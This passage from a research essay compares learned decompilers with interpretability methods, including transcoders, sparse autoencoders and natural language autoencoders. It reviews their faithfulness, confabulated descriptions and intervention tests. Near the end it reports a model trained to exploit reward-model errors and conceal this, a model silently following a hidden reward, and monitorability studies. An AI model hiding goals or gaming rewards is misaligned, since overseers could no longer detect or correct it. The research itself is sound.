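In the smallest model, the replacement agreed with the original almost perfectly. But for two of the three tasks, Write and Read, switching off the features the researchers had picked out had no detectably larger effect than switching off random ones. A replacement can therefore match a model's outputs almost perfectly even when the explanation drawn from it misses what produces them.

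Mao and colleagues conclude that small models learn to route memories before they learn to handle the content. The ten-feature limit may also contribute to this result. In the 8B model, switching off 100 features instead of ten raised the Write gap from 0.224 to 0.358 because the computation was spread over more features. Their published sweep covers only the three larger models, and in the smallest one the Write and Read features were scattered over ten layers. The relevant computation might also happen in the attention layers, which the method holds fixed.

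### Controls with random networks

Researchers also judge sparse models by how easy their features are to describe, using the same kind of test that Korznikov and colleagues applied to the neurons of their sparse transformer. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran text through transformers with random weights and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. In many settings, the description and reconstruction scores were similar to those for trained transformers.

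A likely reason is that the text itself has structure. A random network still gives every word its own pattern of activations and passes that pattern on from layer to layer. An autoencoder can recover those patterns, and a feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe. Such a feature is really present in the random network's activations, so the result doesn't show that the features of trained networks are spurious, only that a high score is no evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned. Heap and colleagues recommend keeping the scores but always comparing them with a random network's, and measuring how abstract the features are.

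*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders explained 71% of the variance in artificial data whose true features were known, but recovered only 9% of those features. On real language models, the researchers compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had either their feature directions or their activation patterns fixed at random. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the ordinary ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when used to detect properties of the text, and 0.73 against 0.72 when used to edit the model's behaviour.

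In defence of the ordinary autoencoders, the baselines are only partly random, and their remaining parameters still learn from the network's activations. Scores averaged over many features could also hide an advantage on the few that matter for a particular question. Still, the burden of showing that training makes a difference is now on those who use the scores. Neither study settles the question for transcoders, which must predict an MLP's output from its input and so can't succeed by copying the structure of a single set of activations.

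On the texts that activated them most strongly, the transcoder adapters' features scored 0.82 to 0.84 for interpretability, only slightly above the 0.80 for the network's ordinary neurons. On randomly chosen texts that activated the features, the score fell to between 0.69 and 0.73, where guessing gives 0.5. Hu and colleagues also ran a check specific to the target network. They recomputed when each feature would fire, using hidden states from the target and then from the base model, and the results from the target matched the adapter's own pattern much more closely.

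### Testing the mechanism by intervention

All these measures compare results on inputs much like the training data, whereas a fuzzer searches for inputs that expose a difference. Switching between the original network and its replacement at layer boundaries, as the bridging loss does, is a stricter test because each part of the network must be replaceable separately. But it doesn't check the computation inside a layer, so a transcoder with the wrong features would pass if its output were close enough to the original's.

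The Dallas experiment could support broader conclusions because it changed the original network. Chatzoudis and colleagues ranked layers by how much they contributed to the transcoder's reconstruction of the last MLP output. Removing the top-ranked contribution lowered accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 80.5% to 74.9%, and keeping only the top four left it unchanged. They call this faithful attribution. However, they removed terms from the transcoder's sum, so the experiment shows only which terms the reconstruction depends on, and a transcoder that attributed the output to the wrong layers would give similar results.

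Hu and colleagues traced words such as "wait", with which reasoning models interrupt themselves, to about 5,600 adapter features. Removing these features from the replacement model more than halved the length of its answers, with no loss of accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. Suppressing the same features in the target model also shortened its answers, with a slight loss of accuracy, so the features affect the behaviour they seemed to explain.

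A successful intervention may be weak evidence for the attribution graph that suggested it. The image model FLUX tends to draw a red stop sign when asked for a white one. Mazur and colleagues tried to correct such errors by suppressing a feature for red together with three others. When they picked the three from the attribution graph, 82% of pictures had the requested colour. When they instead picked features that tended to be active together with the red one, which requires no graph, 77% did, and the difference was not statistically significant. The features picked from the graph destroyed the object less often, in 14% of pictures compared with 22%.

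A graph gets stronger support when it predicts something a simpler method wouldn't. In FLUX, a feature active on the word "dog" appeared in the graph to hold back the cat features. If so, reversing that feature alone should not turn a dog into a cat, because the dog features are still there, and neither should suppressing the dog features alone. Reversing the feature produced no cats in 36 pictures, suppressing the dog features produced one, and doing both produced 13. The joint experiment also used weaker settings than the separate ones, so the comparison is not fully controlled.

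## How far the comparison between the two fields holds

In a 2022 essay, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compared understanding a neural network to reverse-engineering a compiled program, with the network's weights as the binary. That comparison is about the goal of the work, and a narrower one is about training. Learned decompilers and sparse replacement models are both trained to imitate a target, and both can do this well while getting wrong what their users care about. Liu and colleagues make this argument only about decompilers, and Šekrst and Geld make it only about interpretability, so connecting the two is an inference. The parallels that follow are also inferences, except where a named source draws them.

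| | Learned decompiler | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Training target | The programmer's source text | An MLP layer's output vector |
| What users want | Code that behaves like the binary | The mechanism behind the output |
| Success | Same behaviour, yes or no | Closeness, by degree |
| Reference | The binary and, in research, the source | A network whose mechanism nobody wrote down |
| Typical error | An invented field or a changed condition | A feature or shortcut the network doesn't use |
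| Result of perfect training | Correct code, if the input is complete | Possibly a different mechanism |

### Errors that leave no mark

Both losses measure resemblance to a target, and in both fields the resulting errors are hard to see. Ghidra's `undefined4` and the error nodes in an attribution graph mark places where something is missing. Liu and colleagues describe learned decompilation as a move from such visible unknowns to "confident inventions". On the standard benchmarks, 91% of LLM4Decompile's divergences appeared only after it had rewritten Ghidra's output. A transcoder can also be wrong with no visible sign, as with the cross-layer shortcut.

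A learned decompiler writes fluent text itself, but a transcoder's input and output are lists of numbers, and a person or a language model later labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. Šekrst and Geld note that researchers judge these labels by how well they predict when the feature is active. That test can't distinguish what a feature does from something that merely tends to occur with it, so misleading labels are a second source of error, in addition to any caused by the training loss.

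### Exactness, references and ideal solutions

On any one input, a decompiled function is either right or wrong, and a one-character error can make it wrong. Small errors in a replacement model's activations often do much less damage. CLIP and FLUX, for example, mostly kept working with many of their MLP layers replaced. These errors can add up, as they did in the 18-layer language model, but the damage grows gradually. A researcher therefore has to decide how closely the replacement must match the original, and on which inputs, whereas the question of whether two functions are equivalent has a definite answer even when no tool can find it.

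In both fields, people can run the original. This helps someone who wants to know what a function in a binary does, since they can try any input, and Faultless can sometimes prove a match without running anything. Running a network shows little about how it reaches its output, and there is no source code to look up. Researchers therefore build networks whose mechanism they know, such as the sparse transformer, but it is uncertain how far results from these carry over to ordinary networks.

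The losses also have different ideal solutions. With complete inputs, a perfect likelihood model would write only correct code, so a decompiler's developers can keep the objective and do more training or search, as Decaf's developers did. The sparsity penalty can favour a transcoder that works differently from the network, so the transcoder's developers may have to change the objective, for instance by adding a bridging loss.

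### Natural language autoencoders

A more recent interpretability method does produce prose, which makes it the closest counterpart to a learned decompiler. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a pair of language models that translate an activation into English and back. Both start as copies of the network under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives a fixed prompt in which the activation $h$ takes the place of one word's embedding (the vector that normally represents the word), and it writes four or five short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and predicts the activation. Training minimises

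$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2\big],$$

where AV is the verbalizer, AR the reconstructor and $z$ the description. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the squared error as its reward.

This loss does not require $z$ to be true or even readable. In early runs that began from plain copies, some verbalizers began writing garbled text while reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with a supervised stage. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text snippets and writes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each, and both copies train on these summaries paired with the matching activations. After this stage, the reconstructions explain about 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement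 learning then raises this to 60–80%, with a penalty that keeps the verbalizer's writing style close to what it was after the supervised stage.

The descriptions can be useful. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it replied. The researchers then found training examples with prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language.

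### False statements in the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from the descriptions and compare them with the text the network had been reading. The descriptions made false claims at "a substantial rate", which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were more accurate than claims about details. For example, a description of a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

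In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. They gave each description to a judge model that had not seen the text and asked it to pick the true continuation from ten candidates. A judge that had seen the text then checked each claim.

| Network described | Continuation chosen correctly (%) | Claims unsupported or contradicted (%) |
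|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98.0 | 92.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 96.6 | 83.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 98.2 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.0 | 76.4 |

In one case, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description was right that the passage was about his real name, but it listed the wrong names, Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

The last column probably overstates how much is false, because a description may report the network's inference or its guess about what comes next, and the text would support neither. Even so, a description can contain enough to identify the right continuation almost every time while most of its claims lack support.

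Lek and colleagues also retrained autoencoders on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw no clear change on Claude models. The two studies used different models and judges, which may explain the disagreement, but neither found that better reconstruction reduced unsupported claims.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried to reduce false claims in the autoencoders' descriptions. For the last 50 training steps, they rewarded claims that a judge could verify against the text and penalized claims it could refute. Accuracy rose substantially, with little loss on most other tests. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. Similarly, when Faultless rejected GPT-5.5's code, the model could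 copy the Hex-Rays output, which was safer than writing something readable. The autoencoder judge could check only claims about the text, so claims about the network's own processing went unchecked.

### A round trip through a lenient compiler

A natural language autoencoder has no reference text to imitate, unlike a decompiler trained on source code. Its training more closely resembles matching decompilation, with the verbalizer as the decompiler and the reconstructor as the compiler. But a compiler follows fixed rules, while the reconstructor is trained alongside the verbalizer and can closely approximate the activation from a partly wrong description.

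*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) shows how little a single claim affects the reconstructor. Another language model changed one claim in each description, for example from trademark to copyright, and kept 96% to 98% of the wording. The reconstructor then turned both versions into vectors. The original's vector was closer to the true activation in only 60.2% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, this difference could be chance. When the original was instead compared with a description of an activation from a different conversation, its vector was closer in all 320 comparisons.

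Denamganaï assumes that the autoencoder's own description is true, which is doubtful. The experiment used one released checkpoint built on Qwen2.5-7B, and Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims in the released descriptions for that model were unsupported. Many comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, and even a strict reader would have no reason to prefer either. The result is good evidence that the reconstructor responds weakly to single claims, but a poor measure of how well it separates true claims from false ones.

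The loss can also ignore information that is true. Lek and colleagues give an example in which an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down, always with length 1. If $\mu$ is the average of the activations that fit a description, the smallest possible expected error is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert_2.$$

The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but right and left average to zero, so the error stays at 2, the same as with no description. The description "right or up" also rules out two of the four directions, and by the same formula it lowers the error to about 0.59. With the likelihood loss for decompilers, ruling out wrong candidates does lower the loss, because it raises the probability of the right one.

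Lek and colleagues propose a reconstructor that models the whole range of activations compatible with a description, which brings the objective closer to a likelihood. They report that it kept most of the gain in useful information and slowed the growth of unsupported claims. The likelihood is still of the activation rather than the text, and they acknowledge that it may reward unsupported wording.

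### Identifying a state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, an October 2026 critique by Šekrst and Geld, argues that the problem is more fundamental than the error rate. A description might say that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half identifies the state, and the second explains what it does. If the first half is enough to locate the activation, the reconstructor may do just as well when the second half is removed or replaced with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class. A good score then shows that the description picked out the right activation, but it doesn't test the explanation.

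Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that the reconstructor is sensitive to truth: deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Šekrst and Geld reply that all the deleted claims were about the input text, so the experiment did not test explanations of what a state does. Deleting false claims related to the text also hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false claims. They think this suggests that reconstruction depends on how close a claim is to the right topic, and that true claims help more because they are usually the closest.

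Comments and names in decompiled C can be wrong without changing the compiled program, much as descriptions of an autoencoder's features can be wrong without changing its reconstruction. A compiler discards comments, so a sorting function with the comment "checks the licence key" compiles to the same bytes as one with an accurate comment, and even an exact match can't show that the comment is right. But once the bytes match, a reader can check the comment against code whose logic is known to be correct. There is no such code to check an autoencoder's descriptions against.

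Šekrst and Geld make the same objection to cross-layer transcoders. They compare a replacement model to a model organism in biology, such as a mouse studied in place of a human patient. Conclusions about the original depend on a similarity that researchers assume but seldom test.

### Interventions as the missing test

As a remedy, Šekrst and Geld favour changing the state in the original network and checking whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already run experiments of this kind. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation.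 The model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the edit succeeded only about half the time.

In another test, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 gave even numbers without mentioning the reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did. The edit did not specify which kind of number to give, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief behind the choice. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not seem to reproduce with the public version of the model.

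Šekrst and Geld read the result more cautiously. The difference vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may react as it would to a prompt that says even numbers are penalized. The result shows that the state affects the choice, but the state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards one kind of answer. A stricter control would apply the same procedure to a claim already known to be false. If editing an invented detail also changed the model's behaviour in the direction of the edit, a successful edit would be weak evidence that the original claim was true.

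They suggest running such checks routinely on a sample of claims. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim, and researchers should mark it as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and compare the result with what the claim predicts. They also want descriptions to separate the part that identifies a state from the part that explains it.

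Interventions are hardest to interpret where explanations matter most, such as when a model may be hiding a goal. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit errors in a reward model and to conceal this. Automated auditors given its descriptions could find the cause without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The auditors succeeded, but their answers could be graded only because researchers had planted the goal, and a model in ordinary use has no known answer to check against.

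Bazzani and Mossing built a test that has an answer key without planting anything. They showed 31 multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B. A black square marked the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark and asked again to find out whether the mark had caused the error. A judge then tried to identify the cause from the autoencoder's description alone. Scores stopped improving after the first 100 of 500 training steps, although reconstruction continued to improve.

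This fits the critique, since the question is about why the model answered as it did. Another explanation, from Bazzani and Mossing, is that the activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. That would be a further difference from decompilation, because a decompiler reads the whole function, which determines the result for every input. An activation is more like a snapshot of a program's memory, and even a perfect description of it might not reveal what the program would do with other data.
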